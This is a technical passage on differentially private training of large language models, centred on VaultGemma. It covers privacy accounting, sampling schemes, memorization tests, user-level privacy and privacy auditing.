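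This makes balancing more important than in fine-tuning. One option is a balancing loss for each sequence separately, which works with DP-SGD if the privacy unit is a sequence. The loss in quality can be small in ordinary training. In tests with 1-billion-parameter MoE models, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports a validation loss of 2.258 for this method and 2.253 for balancing over the whole batch. However, the per-sequence loss pushes even a purely mathematical text to use all the experts evenly, which can keep experts from specializing, as *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) points out. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found better performance and clearer specialization when balancing covered the whole batch instead of small parts of it.

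Another option is to add noise to the token counts and use them to adjust the router's biases. With VaultGemma's batch size, this should require little extra noise on the gradients. Suppose a model has 60 MoE layers, each sending every token to 8 of 128 experts. An average expert then receives 33 million tokens per step, while one sequence can change the vector of all the counts by a length of at most 1,024 × √(8 × 60), or about 22,000. Noise ten times that large would blur each count by less than 1% of the average. Keeping the same ε would then require only about 0.2% more noise on the gradients. There seems to be no published experiment on this.

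Single ownership would be a poor fit for pretraining. A sequence of 1,024 tokens in such a model makes 8,192 visits to experts in each layer. If the visits are spread evenly, the owner receives less than 1% of them, and the other experts' gradients are discarded. A changing router is less of a problem for the proof, because the program could reassign owners at each step using parameters it has already released, and removing a sequence would still affect only one expert's sum in that step. Dm and colleagues don't analyse this case and leave private training of the router to future work.

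A developer could also train the router on public text and then freeze it, or assign tokens to experts by a fixed rule. Neither option would train the router on private data, but the routing could not adapt to that data or correct an uneven load across experts.

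## Is the reported privacy loss correct?

VaultGemma's reported privacy loss is probably correct, at least for its main training run. A rough recalculation from Google's published settings gives an ε of about 1.7, within the reported limit of 2.0. Other developers have often reported values that are too low because they shuffled their data but calculated ε for a different kind of random sampling. At VaultGemma's noise level, the true ε could be about 25 if a developer made that mistake. Even a correct calculation covers only the training run itself, while a large developer also tunes settings, restarts failed runs, filters data and trains in several stages.

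### From one noisy step to a whole run

For a chosen δ, ε depends on the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps and the probability q that a batch includes a given example. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. The expected batch size is 517,989 sequences, so q is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ and each sequence is used in about four of the 100,000 steps.

The calculation assumes an attacker who knows every other sequence and wants to know whether one target sequence was in the dataset. At each step, the attacker subtracts the other clipped gradients from the noisy sum and measures what remains in the direction of the target's gradient. If the clipping limit is 1, the result x has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In the worst case, its mean is 1 if the target was in the batch and 0 if it wasn't. Noise in the other directions doesn't help the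 attacker, so ε doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

The privacy loss L is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely x is with the target in the dataset, divided by how likely it is without. If the target took part in every step, L would be (2x − 1)/(2σ²). With σ = 0.614 and x = 1, that is 1.32, so a single step would nearly quadruple the attacker's odds. With random sampling, the loss is

L = ln(1 − q + q × e^((2x − 1)/(2σ²))),

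and x = 1 gives only 0.00011. The target is absent from nearly every step, so a high x is almost always just noise.

The losses from separate steps add up because each step uses fresh noise and a fresh random batch. Given the distribution of the total loss L, an accountant can calculate δ for any ε as the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)).

Rényi DP, which dates from 2017, avoids working with the whole distribution. For a chosen number α above 1, it calculates

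R_α = ln(average of e^((α − 1)L)) / (α − 1)

for each step and adds the results. The chance that the total loss exceeds ε is then at most e^((α − 1)(R_α − ε)), where R_α is now the sum over all steps. The accountant tries many values of α and keeps the best bound.

Newer accountants store the distribution of L as a fine histogram, called a privacy loss distribution, and combine the steps numerically with fast Fourier transforms. They round so that rounding error can only overstate the loss. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with σ = 0.5, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶, where the numerical method tightens the guarantee from Rényi DP's ε < 3.43 to ε < 1.96. Google used the numerical method for VaultGemma.

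VaultGemma's ε comes almost entirely from a very rare event, a step in which the target takes part and the noise pushes x far in the same direction. The chance that any single step has a loss above 2 is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, close to VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adding up what such events contribute to δ over all steps gives the estimate of ε ≈ 1.7. The difference from the reported 2.0 may only mean that the dataset had fewer sequences than this estimate assumes.

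### Shuffled data with Poisson figures

These formulas apply to Poisson subsampling, but most training software shuffles the dataset, cuts it into equal batches and goes through them in order. Shuffling is faster because picking random examples from a dataset too large for memory is slow. The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD described shuffling as the practical choice but assumed Poisson subsampling to simplify the analysis. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) reports that state-of-the-art implementations often shuffled the data but stated the privacy guarantee for Poisson subsampling.

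Shuffling protects less than Poisson subsampling because the other examples can reveal the target's position. Suppose every batch has four examples, and every example except the target has a gradient of −1. Batches without the target sum to −4. The target's batch sums to −2 if the target has a gradient of +1, and to −3 if a blank with zero gradient replaces it. Both sums differ from −4, so with little noise the attacker can find the batch and then only has to tell −2 from −3. Under Poisson subsampling, the other examples join batches independently of the target, so they reveal nothing about its position.

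| Training run | ε with Poisson subsampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, one pass of 10,000 steps, δ = 10⁻⁶ | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| σ = 1.3, one pass of 10,000 steps, δ = 10⁻⁶ | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |
| VaultGemma's σ and batch size, four passes, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | at most 2.0 | about 25 |

The first two rows are from Chua and colleagues. In the first, ε would be 10.997 without shuffling, so shuffling adds almost no protection. The attacker's odds could rise by a factor of nearly 60,000, whereas the reported figure implies a factor of about 7. The last row is for data that the developer shuffles once and reads four times in the same order. It uses formulas from *Scalable DP-SGD*, a follow-up paper by Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024).

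The calculation of ε assumes the worst possible dataset and attacker, so a high value doesn't mean that a shuffled model has leaked anything. Shuffling can also need less noise than Poisson subsampling when ε is large. But developers lose little accuracy by sampling correctly. Chua and colleagues trained ad-click prediction models on about 46 million examples and found that both methods gave about the same accuracy at the same noise level.

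### Random batches on fixed-size hardware

Poisson batches vary in size, but Google's TPU chips need inputs of a fixed shape. Chua and colleagues solved this with truncated Poisson subsampling. This method samples as usual, fills empty places with blank examples of zero weight, and drops examples if the batch exceeds the fixed capacity.

As Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, explains, padding doesn't affect privacy because it leaves the sum of the gradients unchanged. Dropping examples does matter. If adding the target to a full batch pushes out another example, the sum can change by two clipped gradients instead of one. The simplest remedy is to make this very unlikely and add at most

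T × (1 + e^ε) × (the chance that one batch is too large)

to δ, where T is the number of steps.

For VaultGemma, this adds little to δ or to the computation. Its batch size varies with a standard deviation of about 720, and the capacity of 524,288 is nearly nine standard deviations above the expected size. The chance of an overflow is about 10⁻¹⁸ per step, so the correction for the whole run is about 10⁻¹², or 1% of δ. The average batch needs about 1.2% padding, consistent with the figure of less than 2% in *VaultGemma*. Chua and colleagues proposed preparing all the batches in advance with a large distributed job. Google instead sampled them in the data loader during training and saw no significant slowdown.

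The proof also requires the batch sizes to stay secret. That is usually no problem if one company trains the model and publishes only the result. In federated training, however, many devices send their updates to a server, which can count them. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, hide the true count by adding a random number of blank examples to each batch. This also helps with truncation, because a blank takes the target's place when the target is removed, so the sum changes by only one gradient. In their experiments with the best noise distribution for the blanks, ε rose by less than 1% once the average number of blanks equalled the standard deviation of the batch size. For a batch like VaultGemma's, that would be about 720 blanks, or 0.14% of the batch.

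### Random allocation

Poisson subsampling leaves some data unused. About 37% of the examples have never been in a batch after one pass's worth of steps, and about 2% after four. Random allocation, also called balls-and-bins sampling, avoids this by assigning each example to one random step in every pass. Unlike shuffling, it assigns each example independently, so the target's position can't be inferred from the positions of the other examples.

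*Less Random, More Private* (2026) derives random allocation as the best sampling scheme in the limit of very low noise. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) reports that random allocation gives slightly better privacy guarantees than Poisson subsampling in nearly all settings, for the same noise and average batch size.

The accounting is harder because the steps are no longer independent. If the target is in step 7, it can't be in any other step of that pass. The accountant has to add likelihood ratios, which are the exponentials of the privacy losses and can range from tiny to enormous. Feldman and Shenfeld store them on a grid whose spacing doubles each time the ratio doubles, which keeps the relative error small across the whole range. In one demanding case, their method took 0.012 seconds and lowered the bound on ε from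 0.985 to 0.92. An earlier method typically needed more than an hour for high accuracy in such cases.

### How little noise is too little?

Some noise levels are too low for strong privacy whatever the accountant. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that one pass over shuffled data in M steps must satisfy at least one of two conditions. Either

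σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or the worst-case attacker has an advantage of at least about

½ × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

The advantage is the amount by which the attacker's false-positive and false-negative rates together fall below 1, which is their total for random guessing.

In the proof's attack, the attacker subtracts everything known and is left with M noisy numbers. If the target was in the data, exactly one of them is shifted upwards by 1/σ standard deviations. The attacker guesses "present" if the largest number is high enough. The largest of M pure-noise values is typically a little below √(2 ln M) standard deviations, so if the shift is bigger than that, the number from the target's step tends to stand out.

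One pass over VaultGemma's data takes about 24,500 steps, which gives a noise threshold of σ = 0.22. Below it, an attacker starting from even odds could be right at least 73% of the time if the data is shuffled. Ertan and van Dijk extend the result to Poisson subsampling, where an attacker could be right at least 64% of the time below the same threshold. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is 2.8 times the threshold. At that noise level, the shift the attacker looks for is only 1.6 standard deviations, while the largest of 24,500 noise values is usually around 4 standard deviations, so this attack would rarely find the right step.

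However, being at the threshold is far from enough for strong privacy. For the image dataset CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the threshold is 0.29, and Ertan and van Dijk calculate that ε is at least 19.5 after one pass through the data and at least 219 after 25. The threshold falls slowly as the number of steps grows, and is still 0.16 for a billion steps.

Ertan and van Dijk consider the result a serious obstacle to accurate private training. With σ = 0.29 and batches of 128, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 passes. But the harm depends on the noise-batch ratio, which was nearly 2,000 times VaultGemma's in that experiment. For large-scale pretraining, the main obstacle is the compute needed for large batches, since developers can already add much more noise than the threshold requires.

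The same researchers later proved positive results for random allocation. van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, show that with σ = 1 and about 1.14 million steps in a single pass, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.01. Their theorem only applies if σ is at least √(3/ln M), among other conditions. A later paper by Ertan and van Dijk (2026), *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, gives a formula that works for any settings. If the odds are even at the start, the attacker is right with probability at most

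½ + ¼ × √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1),

where E is the number of passes.

With VaultGemma's noise, 24,500 steps per pass and four passes, the formula says the attacker can be right at most 51.2% of the time. VaultGemma didn't use random allocation, but its guarantee should be similar. The definition of DP with ε = 2 alone would allow the attacker to be right 88% of the time. Both figures can be correct because ε also covers the rare runs in which the noise exposes the target, whereas the formula averages over all runs.

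### Does the attacker really see every update?

All these calculations assume that the attacker sees every noisy update. The proof of the noise threshold also assumes that the attacker knows the size of each batch and the sum of all the other clipped gradients in it. Someone who downloads VaultGemma gets only the final weights, which combine the effects of 100,000 updates. Ertan and van Dijk suggest that their result may reflect the limitations of this assumption more than a weakness in DP-SGD.

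The final model probably reveals much less than the full set of updates, but no one can prove a smaller ε for DP-SGD in general. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Annamalai that, without further assumptions, publishing only the last model does not improve the guarantee under Poisson subsampling. Ertan and van Dijk prove something similar for random allocation by constructing a model, loss and optimizer whose final parameters reveal as much as a worst-case attacker could learn from all the updates. For example, a model could save the result of each step in a separate parameter.

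Real language models don't work like that, but to prove a better guarantee we would have to use some property that they have and that rules out such cases. Assuming a convex loss gives some improved bounds, but the loss of a neural network isn't convex. The stronger assumption is also useful in practice, because the guarantee still holds if the developer publishes intermediate checkpoints or someone steals them.

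### Noise that partly cancels

DP-SGD normally draws new noise at every step, and the noise accumulates in the model. Matrix mechanisms correlate the noise across steps so that later steps cancel part of the noise that earlier steps added. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (Schuchardt and Kalinin, 2026) describes the general method, in which a matrix sets how much of each earlier noise vector to add or subtract.

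In a two-step run that uses each example only once, ordinary DP-SGD adds independent noise z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1, so the total noise has variance 2. A matrix mechanism might add z₁ and then z₂ − ½z₁, which makes the total ½z₁ + z₂, with variance 1.25. However, the second step also carries information about the first step's noise, which makes an example in the first step easier to detect. Keeping the same privacy guarantee requires 25% more variance in z₁ and z₂. The total variance becomes 1.56, still 22% less than with independent noise, although the variance after the first step rises from 1 to 1.25.

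With many steps there is more noise to cancel, but the program needs the earlier noise vectors. At four bytes per number, one vector for a trillion-parameter model takes 4 TB. A matrix that uses all the earlier steps could require up to 400,000 TB by the end of a run of 100,000 steps. Banded versions use only the most recent vectors:

| Noise | Earlier vectors needed | Extra memory for a trillion parameters |
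|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | none |
| Correlated over 4 steps | 3 | 12 TB |
| Correlated over 64 steps | 63 | 252 TB |
| Correlated over 100,000 steps | up to 99,999 | 400,000 TB |

For comparison, the parameters, gradients and optimizer values in ordinary training take about 16 TB. In some designs, the program could regenerate old noise from its random seeds instead of storing it. With batches as large as VaultGemma's, generating 63 extra vectors should take far less computation than computing the gradients.

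Correlated noise also complicates the accounting, because the steps can't be treated separately. An earlier method for random allocation estimated ε by random simulation. It needs 100,000 times as many samples for δ = 10⁻⁸ as for δ = 10⁻³, and its bound holds only with high probability. Schuchardt and Kalinin instead calculate a bound that holds with certainty. The running time of their Rényi method grows exponentially with the band's width, so for wide bands they ignore weak correlations between distant steps and add a correction. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) extends the accounting for another sampling scheme to truncated batches.

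### Tuning, restarts and later training stages

A privacy accountant can include any computation that has its own DP guarantee, but only if the developer enters it. VaultGemma's reported ε seems to cover only the final run, since that run's settings are enough to explain the value. Earlier test runs tried seven learning rates for each configuration. If those runs used the private data, the choice of settings can reveal something about that data.

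If seven trials each have ε = 2, simple addition gives a total of 14. The total can be smaller, a small multiple of one trial's ε, if the developer runs a random number of trials and releases only the best result. Trials without noise have no finite ε, so no privacy accountant can include them. In practice the leak may be tiny, because a choice among seven learning rates conveys at most 2.8 bits, but the formal guarantee no longer covers the whole process.

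Whether restarting training adds to the privacy loss depends on the reason for the restart. If a chip fails for reasons unrelated to the data, the program can return to a checkpoint and continue with fresh batches and noise, with no extra privacy loss as long as nobody sees the discarded steps. If engineers go back because the model has become worse, they are using information from the discarded steps, so the privacy accounting should include those steps. An engineer who looks at the model's exact loss on private examples gets information with no noise added. Reusing old noise with a new batch is particularly dangerous, because anyone who sees both updates can subtract one from the other and cancel the noise.

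Later training stages that reuse the data add to the total privacy loss by composition. Feldman and Shenfeld designed their method so that developers can combine its results with those of other stages. But even one later stage of ordinary training on the same private documents removes the guarantee for those documents.

### Data preparation

Privacy accounting starts with a finished dataset, so it doesn't cover how the developer prepared it. VaultGemma uses the same non-private tokenizer as earlier Gemma models, with a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries. If developers build a tokenizer from private text without DP, an unusual name that occurs often enough could become an entry that anyone can read. Developers could avoid this by using public text or by choosing the vocabulary with DP.

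A filter can be harmless if it judges each document separately by a fixed rule, because removing one document then doesn't affect the others. But when a program drops near-duplicates, removing one document can change which others are kept. Suppose document B is similar to A and C, which aren't similar to each other. A program that checks them in order keeps A, drops B and keeps C. Without A, it would keep B and drop C, so removing one document changes the status of all three. Group privacy could cover this if the developer limited how many documents one removal can affect. VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't include these effects because it covers sequences only after the documents have been selected and split.

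### Rounding errors and software bugs

The proofs assume perfect Gaussian noise, but computers round numbers. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) recounts how Mironov first showed in 2012 that rounding can break a privacy guarantee. Rounding can make some outputs possible with one dataset but not with its neighbour, so seeing such an output reveals which dataset was used. Mironov attacked Laplace noise, another common choice, and Jin and colleagues later found similar attacks on Gaussian noise. The time a program takes to generate noise can also leak information, as *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) notes.

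These flaws concern the exact value of a noisy output, so an attacker who has only a language model's final weights would find them hard to exploit, but they still leave a gap in the proof. One solution is noise that takes only discrete values, though this can require a new privacy analysis. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes a discrete method whose output counts as post-processing of ordinary Gaussian noise, so developers can keep their existing privacy accountants.

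Ordinary bugs may be a bigger risk. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes tests of several DP libraries. One program ran two private computations on the same column but counted only one, so it reported a privacy loss of ε when the true loss was 2ε. The tests also showed that the Opacus library used the exact dataset size, which is itself private under the usual definition.

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) finds that dividing the noisy gradient sum by a number that depends on the private data can make the privacy guarantee much weaker than reported, even for large datasets under practical settings. By default, Opacus divides this sum by the expected batch size, rounded down to a whole number. With 10,000 examples and a sampling rate of 1%, the divisor is 100. Removing one example lowers the expected size to 99.99 and the divisor to 99, which makes the whole update,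 including its noise, about 1% larger. In a model with a billion parameters, an attacker who sees the update can measure the size of the noise to well within 1%. Dividing by a fixed public number that doesn't depend on the private data fixes the problem.

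## Does the guarantee protect a person or only a stretch of text?

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, rather than a person. Protection is weaker for a document that fills several sequences, a passage that many websites copy, or a person whom many documents mention. A developer who knows who wrote each text can extend the guarantee to everything one person wrote, but this requires adding much more noise. Developers rarely know who wrote web text, and even if they did, the guarantee would not cover what other people wrote about that person.

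### Repeated and long documents

Google drew VaultGemma's documents from many sources and weighted some more heavily than others. According to *VaultGemma*, Google drew some documents up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. A program then joined short documents and split long ones to make sequences of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee applies to these sequences, so two sequences with the same text count as separate units.

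The group privacy formula extends the guarantee to several sequences at once. The table's last column gives a rough direct estimate from VaultGemma's training settings.

| Sequences | Example | ε from the formula | δ from the formula | Direct estimate of ε at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a short document drawn once | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 |
| 2 | a short document drawn twice | 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 |
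| 7 | a short document drawn seven times | 14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 |
| 10 | a document that fills ten sequences | 20 | 0.008 | 7 |
| 13 | a document that fills 13 sequences | 26 | above 1 | 8 |

For seven copies, the formula would let an attacker's odds rise by a factor of 1.2 million. For 13 sequences it guarantees nothing.

The formula is so pessimistic because it must hold for every private algorithm. In VaultGemma's training, each batch contained only about one sequence in 24,500, so copies of a document almost always landed in different batches and each copy got fresh noise. The chance that any two of seven copies ever shared a batch is about 0.35%. The direct estimates use this fact and assume all copies push the model in the same direction. Google does not report such estimates. An ε of 6 is still weak, because it lets the odds rise by a factor of about 400.

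### Does VaultGemma memorize its training text?

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million samples from its training data, spread evenly over the sources. It gave the model 50 tokens of each sample and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. The non-private Gemma models all reproduced some samples. VaultGemma reproduced none, even when Google accepted continuations that differed by up to 10%.

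In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi objected that a uniform sample misses the passages most at risk, because models almost never memorize text they saw only once. They ran a similar test on 14,460 passages from the Pile, a public collection of text. They report that each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile and that its first half has only one continuation there. The table shows the percentage of passages that each model completed.

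| Model | Exact match | Up to 10% different |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6 | 21.2 |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate of exact matches rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%.

Both results fit the guarantee, because it gives little protection to a passage that occurs in dozens of training sequences. Google's sample must have contained very little text of this kind. If such text had made up just 0.01% of the sample, a reproduction rate of 7.6% would have produced about eight exact matches.

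Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check how many of the passages it contained, or in how many sequences. Counts from the Pile are only a rough guide, and even these are disputed. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) uses passages from what appears to be the same benchmark and describes them as occurring only once. Diwan and colleagues also report no comparison with text that could not have been in the models' training data. A model can sometimes complete a predictable passage it was not trained on, so some of the 7.6% may not be memorization. VaultGemma's rate may also be lower partly because it is a smaller and weaker model than Gemma 2 2B.

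In one of their examples, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking code of 40 characters, and correctly produced the second half. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about 1 in 10²⁴. If Google's guarantee is correct, a hash that occurred in ten training sequences would have had less than a 1% chance of being learned this way, so this one probably occurred in more than ten. That is plausible because some hashes, such as the hash of an empty file, are common in public code.

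Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the answers matched real people. The researchers do not count this as firm evidence of memorization, because a common name paired with a large employer can match someone by chance.

Private training can protect repeated data even where the group privacy formula gives no meaningful guarantee. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* tested this by adding email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the values that occurred ten times. With clipping but no noise, Llama reached that level only at 50 repetitions and Gemma only at 20. With private training at ε = 5, none of the four models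 reproduced any of the values, even at 50 repetitions, for which the formula gives ε = 250.

### Protecting everything one person wrote

User-level differential privacy treats all of one person's data as the privacy unit, so someone with a thousand messages in the dataset has the same ε as someone with one. When the unit is a single example, people who contribute more examples get weaker protection, as *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out.

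*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) compares two ways to train with this guarantee. Both first cap the number of examples per user and discard the rest. Example-level sampling then draws random examples, as in ordinary DP-SGD, and adds enough noise to protect as many examples as the cap allows one user. User-level sampling draws random users, puts all their remaining examples in the batch and limits each user's total effect on the update.

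Example-level and user-level sampling both need more noise to protect a user, because one user can affect the model more than one example can. Suppose every user has 100 sequences. With example-level sampling, a user takes part in training about 100 times as often as a single sequence would, and several of the user's sequences can land in the same batch. With user-level sampling, the program can clip each user's combined gradient to a length of 1, but VaultGemma's batch of 518,000 sequences would contain only 5,180 users. For the same noise multiplier, the noise-batch ratio would be 100 times as high. Averaging over 100 sequences makes each user's gradient more reliable, which recovers some of the loss. To bring the ratio back down, a developer would need 100 times as many users in both the batch and the dataset. McKenna and colleagues avoid this problem in their scaling-law results by assuming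 that each person contributes one sequence.

For example-level sampling, Ganesh and Charles found that earlier work had added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary. Under the general conversion from examples to users, ε grows exponentially with the cap, but they calculated it directly and found that it grows nearly linearly.

They then fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and on news articles from the CC-News dataset. User-level sampling usually gave the better model, but example-level sampling did better on the news articles when the privacy budget was strict or there was little compute. Both methods improved on the model without fine-tuning.

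A higher cap requires more noise, but a lower one discards more data. Trying many caps takes too much compute for large models, so Ganesh and Charles looked for rules to set the cap in advance. For example-level sampling, setting it to the median number of examples per user worked well. For user-level sampling, they chose the cap with the lowest predicted noise.

### Who owns a web page?

To train with user-level DP, a developer has to know which user each text belongs to. An email provider knows this because every message comes from an account. Text crawled from the web usually isn't labelled by user. One person may post under several names, and hundreds of people may edit the same wiki page. A developer could treat each website as one user, but a large site can hold text by millions of people, and hiding the effect of all that text would take an enormous amount of noise.

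Even perfect labels would identify only who wrote a text, not the people it is about. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, where names and addresses recur across messages and many emails belong to threads that quote earlier ones.

Suppose an employee tells five colleagues about an illness by email, and each of them quotes the message in a reply, so that six people have written emails containing the same private fact. A user-level guarantee for the employee doesn't cover the five copies in the colleagues' replies. If ε is 2 for each user, the group privacy formula gives ε = 6 × 2 = 12 for all six together.

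To protect the employee fully, the privacy unit would have to include every text that mentions their illness, whoever wrote it. Nobody can find all of these texts on the web. This would also keep models from learning useful facts. If the unit were every text about a particular politician, a model trained with a small ε could hardly learn that the politician exists.

### Auditing a privacy guarantee

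An auditor attacks a trained model to find out how much it reveals. A successful attack proves that the true ε is at least a certain value, so an audit can expose a bug or an accounting mistake. It can't prove that ε is small, because a better attack may exist.

The usual attack is membership inference, which means guessing whether a given example was in the training data. In the simplest version, the attacker calculates the model's loss on the example and guesses "yes" if the loss is below some threshold. Differential privacy limits how well any such attack can work:

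true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

If an attack classifies 50% of training examples and 5% of other examples as training data, ε must be at least ln(0.50/0.05) ≈ 2.3, ignoring δ and sampling error.

Early audits trained the model many times with one unusual example, called a canary, and many times without it. Sampling error makes many runs necessary. Even if an attack produced no false positives in 1,000 runs without the canary, the true false-positive rate could still be about 0.3%. A perfect attack would then prove only that ε is at least 5.8.

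*UniAud* (2025) estimates that auditing with a single run saves at least 1,000 training runs. Training VaultGemma 1,000 times would take 33 times as many operations as training DeepSeek-V4-Pro once. Training a private trillion-parameter model 1,000 times would take at least 6 × 10³⁰ operations.

*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a single-run method that uses many canaries at once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the attacker guesses the result of each flip and may skip the uncertain ones. If δ = 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. If 80 out of 100 guesses are correct, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 0.96. Using only one run can make the bound looser.

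### How much do audits of language models find?

Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned several small models with ε = 4 and obtained lower bounds on ε of up to about 1.3. Their best-performing canaries were strings of random tokens followed by a token that occurred nowhere else in the data. On GPT-2, these canaries gave an average bound of 0.97, compared with 0.09 for canaries that ended in an ordinary random token. The number of guesses also limited the bound, since even a perfect score on 100 guesses would have proved only that ε is at least 2.99, at 99% confidence.

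These experiments made the attack easier than it would be in pretraining. The models were trained on each canary about 100 times, and only to predict its last token. The bound fell to zero when they were either trained on each canary about once or trained to predict every token, as in pretraining. VaultGemma was trained to predict every token, and each sequence appeared only about four times in its training, so a similar audit might find nothing even if the model's true ε were well above 2.

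Audits of image models come much closer to the proven values. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji et al., 2026) reports that earlier work got within about 30% of the proven ε in several settings, including some where the attacker sees only the final model. The low numbers for language models may therefore reflect weak attacks more than strong privacy.

Modi and colleagues also found a way to lower the ε that audits measure without changing the proven guarantee. Their program removes training examples that are unusual according to the privately trained model, including most canaries. Existing audits then measured an ε close to zero, and the model lost almost no accuracy. Either the true ε is smaller than the proven one, or the audits need better attacks.

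Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* that even one extra training run can be too expensive for models with trillions of parameters. Outsiders also can't plant anything in a company's training data. Rossi and colleagues instead use random strings already in the data, such as hashes. For each real string, the auditor generates, say, 31 fake ones in the same format and checks which of the 32 the model finds most likely. If the model had learned nothing, the real string would come first about 3% of the time. Under a guarantee of ε = 4 and δ = 0, it could come first up to 64% of the time.

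They used this method on models of up to a billion parameters that they had fine-tuned with DP. In a related test on Pythia-12B, an open model trained without privacy, a simple attack ranked a real string above a fake one 58.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. To audit VaultGemma this way, an outsider would need to know which strings were in Google's training data and how often each one occurred. The counts matter because a string in many sequences tests group privacy and not the ε for one sequence.

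Ordinary text is harder to use because the auditor needs comparable text that the model has not seen. Cebere and colleagues give the example of books from before 2020 and books from after 2023. An attack could tell the two groups apart by topic and vocabulary even if the model had learned nothing from either. Their method estimates how well someone could separate the groups without the model and corrects the result for that. For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the correction cut the measured leakage by more than half. When they compared Enron emails with emails from a spam collection, the two sets were so different that the corrected lower bound was zero.

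The developer can avoid both the extra run and the mismatched comparison by planting canaries in the run that produces the final model. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, but warn that a good audit result is often not enough to call a model private. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails, adding canaries that the same model had written with a high randomness setting. These canaries were unusual but mostly still structured like language, and the attack detected them more reliably than earlier kinds of canary.

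Because the canaries contain nobody's private data, a developer can repeat some of them and measure how quickly protection weakens as the repetitions increase. Mitchell and colleagues repeated theirs up to 30 times, mostly in training runs without DP. A few thousand canaries would add almost nothing to the cost of a private trillion-parameter run, and the repeated ones would give at least some evidence of how well it protects people whose details appear in many documents.

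## Is it enough to protect the fine-tuning data?

Protecting the fine-tuning data is enough if the sensitive data appears only there. A hospital could take a model pretrained on web text without DP, fine-tune it on patient notes with DP, and truthfully claim a privacy guarantee for the notes. The guarantee would not cover personal details in the web text. Using DP only for fine-tuning is the cheapest established way to train a very large model on private data, and researchers have used it on models with up to 175 billion parameters.

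### Why fine-tuning is easier

Suppose the hospital has 15,000 notes of 200 tokens each and makes ten training passes over them. That is 30 million tokens, about a millionth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro processed in pretraining. The computation stays small even if privacy requires many more passes. Each of Ramesh and colleagues' private fine-tuning runs took about 24 hours on one A100 GPU, whereas VaultGemma's pretraining used 2,048 chips.

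The hospital also doesn't have to train all the parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a layer with 16,384 inputs and outputs and a rank of 8, A and B together have 262,144 entries, while W has 268 million, or 1,024 times as many. With the same noise on each entry, the norm of the noise vector is 32 times smaller. If every layer had 1,024 times fewer trained parameters, one example's gradient in a trillion-parameter model would take up 2 GB instead of 2 TB.

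Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, analyse what training fewer parameters does to the loss. In their upper bound on the loss after one update, the noise contributes

½βη²dσ²C²,

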